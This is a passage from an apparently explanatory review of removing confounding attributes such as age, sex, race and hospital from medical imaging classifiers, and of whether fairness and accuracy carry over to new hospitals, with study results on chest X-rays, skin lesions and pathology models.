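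| Tool | What a high value or bright area shows | What a low value or dark area leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The attribute is recoverable from the features | A stronger probe, or one within a single label, might recover it |
| dcor² | Features and attribute are related, if the value exceeds that for shuffled labels | The relation may involve only a few features |
| Saliency map | That part of the image influences the prediction | The attribute may also affect other parts of the image |

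The most direct test of whether a classifier uses an attribute is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues did this with artificial text, and the results had a correlation of 0.83 with their spuriousness score. For brain scans, the nearest equivalent is an age-matched test like the one in the HIV study.

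## Performance at new hospitals and on new datasets

The age-matched test in the HIV study used people from the same cohort as the training scans. A hospital that adopts a network will use it on other patients, often with another scanner, and good results in one setting need not carry over to the next. "Generalisation" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own test:

| The network also works on | Suitable test | Example |
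|---|---|---|
| New people from the same source | Cross-validation | The Gender Shades photographs |
| A population in which attribute and label are linked differently | A balanced or matched test set | The age-matched part of the HIV cohort |
| A source that supplied no training images | An outside dataset | The brain-scan collections that Dinsdale and colleagues left out of training |

In the invented cohort of 200, the classifier that used age scored 78 percent, or 70 percent with balanced groups. If the link between age and diagnosis were reversed, with 40 older patients, 60 younger patients, 80 older controls and 20 younger controls, it would score 62 percent, while the classifier that did not use age would still score 75 percent. These figures assume that each classifier keeps its accuracy within each of the four combinations of age and diagnosis. A new scanner may change those accuracies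 too, and reweighting the old results cannot show by how much.

Cross-validation takes the training and test images from one collection, so it tests only whether a classifier works on new people from the same source, or the same sources if the collection pools several. Lu and colleagues evaluated MDN only on people at UCSF, but UCSF was not a new hospital because the training scans included other people from there. In the other medical experiments with BR-Net, CF-Net, PMDN and R-MDN, the test scans also came from sources that had supplied training scans.

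Removing an attribute makes most sense when its link with the label is expected to change. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explains why, as mentioned earlier, removal can't be both effective and harmless when training and test data follow the same distribution. An ideal standard network encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the label in the training data; otherwise there is nothing to remove. Discarding the attribute is harmless only if it adds no information about the label in the test data. Both conditions can hold only if the two distributions differ, and even then a benefit isn't guaranteed. Jones and colleagues offer this limit as the reason that *MEDFAIR* and similar benchmarks found no consistent gain. The proof covers full independence and unlimited data.

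### Chest X-rays from six sources

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested thousands of networks outside the hospital that supplied their training images. They had posted the study in 2023 as *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. Most of the networks were trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, and five other collections served as the new sites. The table gives the share of images showing each condition.

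| Collection | Place | Images | Fluid around the lungs | Enlarged heart | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 38.6% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 11.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 5.9% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 7.5% | 22.6% | 0.7% |

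The four tasks were detecting each of the three conditions and recognising an X-ray with no abnormality. The four attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. Yang and colleagues compared six methods: standard training, resampling, Group DRO, the gradient reversal of Ganin and colleagues (DANN), a version of DANN that conditions on the label (CDANN), and averaging the network's weights over the course of training, which ignores the attribute. They trained each combination of task, attribute and method with 12 settings and three random starts, for a total of 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks on the Boston images. They did not test BR-Net's correlation loss or a regression layer.

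Their fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of ill people the network misses. They compared people aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with White ones, women with men, and Black women with White men. In Boston, the gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues used a logistic-regression probe to measure how strongly each network encoded an attribute. Networks that encoded the attribute more strongly had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined in the no-abnormality task, 0.81 for age and enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race and fluid, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Brown and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.22 for age and fluid in their original data. One possible reason is that Brown and colleagues deliberately varied the amount of age information, while Yang and colleagues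 pooled networks whose settings may have affected both the encoding and the gap.

Removal worked well in Boston. Standard networks' miss rates for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Group DRO and gradient reversal, an adversarial method, could close this gap at a similar AUC. Wang and colleagues and NH-Fair got worse results from adversarial training.

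A network is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match outcomes, so that 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the disease. In the no-abnormality task, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Some conflict between smaller fairness gaps and equal calibration is unavoidable, because a network generally can't equalise error rates and stay calibrated in every group when the disease is more common in some groups than in others.

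### Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere

Networks that had a high AUC in Boston also tended to have one at the new sites, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues correlated each network's fairness gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere, for all 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, where the fairest networks in Boston tended to be among the least fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were below 0.5, so fairness in Boston was a reasonably reliable guide to fairness elsewhere for only half the combinations.

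A simple identity explains how this can happen:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate) − (change in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a standard network was trained on the Stanford images for the no-abnormality task. On those images, the share of ill people it called healthy differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. On the Boston images, that share rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Training that narrowed the gap at Stanford could hardly have helped, because the gap there was already close to zero.

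Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only the training site should choose a network. They kept the networks whose AUC was no more than 5 percent below the best standard network's, and applied eight rules for choosing among them. For each rule, they compared the chosen network's gap at a new site with the smallest gap of any network there. Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about the attribute gave smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of each training method's fairest network in Boston, gradient reversal had the smallest average gap at the new sites.

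This is the best evidence that adversarial removal can help at a new hospital, but the reported P values exaggerate its strength. The averages cover 42 combinations of site, task and attribute, and the P values are about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the rule and 10⁻¹¹⁷ for gradient reversal against standard training. The rank-sum test used can't produce values that small from 42 results on each side, so it was probably applied to the 1,000 resampled averages drawn for the confidence intervals. If so, the P values depend on the number of resamples and don't show how large or dependable the benefit is.

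The 42 combinations are also spread unevenly across datasets. CheXpert supplies 16 of them because it is the only outside dataset that records race. VinDr has only about 45 X-rays with a collapsed lung, too few to measure precisely how miss rates differ between men and women. Yang and colleagues also chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset. If they did this for the outside datasets too, a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to do the same.

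The Boston analysis was repeated on photographs of skin lesions and the retina, but without testing at new sites. For skin lesions, the gaps between groups were below 2 points, so there was little to correct. For retinas, the miss rate for retinopathy differed by 43 points between people aged 18 to 40 and people aged 60 to 80. Removing age information narrowed that gap with little loss of AUC.

### Why a correction can fail at a new hospital

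MDN's coefficients are fitted to the old data, so they can be wrong for a new dataset. Lu and colleagues justify reusing them at test time by arguing that the relation between features and metadata is fixed once the network stops changing. This is reasonable for new people from the same source, but the relation can differ on a new scanner. If a feature rises by 1 per decade of age on the old scanner and by 2 on a new scanner with higher contrast, MDN subtracts 1 per decade and leaves half the age trend. If the feature rises by only 0.5 on the new scanner, MDN introduces a trend of −0.5 per decade.

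The problem is worse when the metadata identify the hospital, because MDN has no coefficient for a new one. In Lu and colleagues' brain-scan study, a fourth hospital would have a zero in all the yes-or-no columns, so the layer would subtract nothing. In the earlier two-hospital example, the corrected feature averaged 4 at both hospitals. If the feature averages 10 at a third hospital and is left uncorrected, the classifying head receives values unlike those it was trained on. Estimating a coefficient for the third hospital requires images from it and their diagnoses, because without the diagnoses the layer can't distinguish an effect of the scanner from a sicker group of patients. R-MDN can keep updating its coefficients as new stages of training data arrive, but it too needs labelled images, because *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* includes the label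 in the regression.

An adversarial head doesn't need metadata at test time, but it constrains the features only on images like those it was trained on. If the head is trained to distinguish hospitals A and B, the extractor learns to remove the differences between those two. If hospital C prints a marker in the corner of every X-ray, the marker may change the features in any way, because the head never penalised the extractor for responding to it. BR-Net's failure when the confounding blob no longer appeared in the generated images is probably an example of this problem.

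If all the training images come from one hospital, a head that predicts the hospital has nothing to distinguish. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, point out that adversarial training and several related methods then reduce to standard training. A head that predicts age can still work within one hospital, but it does not limit the effects of the scanner.

Every method that relies on recorded attributes leaves in place the differences that nobody recorded. Hua and Zhou give an example from microscope slides of mouth tissue. They recoloured one public set of images to imitate five laboratories with different stains, and trained on four at a time. Their own method, which makes a network less sensitive to stain, reached an AUC of 90.6 percent on the fifth. They then tested all ten methods on images from 150 real patients at other institutions, and every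 method fell to chance. They attribute this to magnification, because those images showed the tissue at a different scale. They warn that results on simulated stains do not show how well a method will perform in practice.

Even if a method removes an attribute perfectly, the share of flagged people who have the disease still depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a network detects 90 percent of the people with fluid around their lungs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, at every hospital and in every group. At Stanford's rate of 38.6 percent, 85 percent of the people it flags have the condition, compared with only 36 percent at Alicante's rate of 5.9 percent.

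### Adversarial heads on outside images

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, report that removing information about the instrument that took each picture helped melanoma classifiers generalise to outside datasets. They trained the networks on 35,574 images from the ISIC archive and removed the instrument information with the adversarial heads of Kim and colleagues and of Alvi and colleagues, separately and combined. Their test sets included 1,011 lesions from a dermatology atlas, each photographed both through a skin microscope and with an ordinary camera, and 852 images from the Asan dataset. Both sets cover a wider range of ethnic groups than the training images. A third test set gives weaker support because its microscope images also came from the ISIC archive, although they removed the duplicates.

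An earlier project reported less encouraging results. It used seven heads to remove seven kinds of artefact, such as rulers, and concluded that Kim and colleagues' method was not ready for the task, though it found some improvement on images very different from the training set.

Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *AdFair-CLIP*, added an adversarial head to CLIP, a type of network that learns by matching images to text, in this case chest X-rays to radiologists' reports. The head tried to predict race or sex from the image and text features together. Yi and colleagues averaged the percentage improvement over ordinary CLIP on five fairness measures:

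| Pretraining and further training | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert Plus, no further training | 54.3% | 45.4% |
| CheXpert Plus, then a classifier on 10% of its labels | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR, then a classifier on 10% of CheXpert Plus labels | 31.9% | 32.2% |

The test X-rays all came from CheXpert Plus, so the last row is the closest to a test at a new hospital. Much of the benefit remained there, and accuracy rose slightly, from 55.6 to 57.8 percent in the race experiment. But the final classifier had learned from labelled images from the test hospital, so the hospital was not a fully new source. The test set was also small, with 90 images for each of five diseases. If the three racial groups were equally common within each disease, each group had 30 images per disease, and one more correct answer would raise its detection rate by over three percentage points.

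### Large pretrained models in pathology

Many medical teams now take features from a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images, and train only a small classifier on top. Pathology collections often span many hospitals, but the features still show which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre, which was easier to predict from the features than the type of cancer.

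Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left eleven pretrained networks unchanged and used gradient reversal to train a small layer on top of each. The task was to distinguish two kinds of breast cancer in 4,029 patches from four hospitals. With UNI2-H, a recent network, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy on the cancer type stayed at 92 percent. With another network, Phikon-v2, the hospital AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76.

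These figures may overstate how much hospital information was removed. For some models, accuracy in predicting the hospital fell to 18 or 19 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals. This suggests that the scores come from the adversarial head itself, and Zhang doesn't describe training a new probe on the adapted features. All four hospitals also supplied training images, so the experiment doesn't test performance at a new hospital.

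In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested ComBat, a standard statistical correction closer to MDN, on six pretrained models and four cancer datasets, each with two centres. ComBat estimates how each centre shifts and stretches every feature, then reverses both effects. The researchers varied the link between centre and diagnosis in the training slides from none to complete. At the halfway point, for example, one centre might supply 75 percent of the malignant slides and 25 percent of the benign ones. In the test slides, centre and diagnosis were always unrelated.

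Accuracy fell as the link between centre and disease in the training slides grew stronger, so the classifiers were using the centre as a shortcut. ComBat didn't reliably help. Each configuration was scored by its balanced accuracy, averaged over all strengths of the link, and ComBat lowered this score in 34 of 48 configurations. Over all 48, the average change was a loss of 0.63 points, with individual effects ranging from a gain of 7.8 to a loss of 8.5. When the link is complete, the data can't show whether a difference between slides comes from the centre or the disease, so some of the losses may have occurred because the task was impossible. MDN would have the same difficulty. Since both centres supplied training slides, the study is evidence about performance when the link changes, rather than performance at a new hospital.

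Retraining the pretrained model itself has looked more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes the PathoROB benchmark, which covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 centres. The benchmark's robustness index measures whether images with similar features share a biological type rather than a centre. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the index for every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The largest gain was for Phikon-v2, which rose from 0.470 to 0.836.

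The same paper tested whether the features could be used to pick out matching tissue from 256 candidates when the scanner or stain was new. Phikon-v2's success rate rose from 86 to more than 99 percent across scanners, and from 70 to 90 percent across stains. The test covered new scanners and stains but not new tissue, and the ability to match images transfers more easily than the ability to diagnose. Contrastive training, which pulls the features of matching images together, also differs from using an adversarial head or a regression layer.

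### Use in clinics and products

None of the studies discussed so far reports a clinic or commercial product that uses BR-Net, CF-Net or MDN. Even ordinary testing at outside hospitals is far from routine. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 27 tested a network at a centre that had not supplied training data, where accuracy was lower by a median of 6.4 points. Twelve of the studies concerned a regulated device, but none reported a method for reducing bias that researchers had validated prospectively, on patients recruited for the purpose. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that some networks lost up to 24 percent of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) on outside data.

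According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require outside validation of medical AI and relies on the developer's own assessment. They argue in their 2023 preprint that a developer's assurance that a network was fair when tested doesn't guarantee it will be fair at another hospital, and that monitoring the network in use may be more useful. To monitor fairness, a hospital would have to record its patients' protected attributes and confirmed diagnoses.
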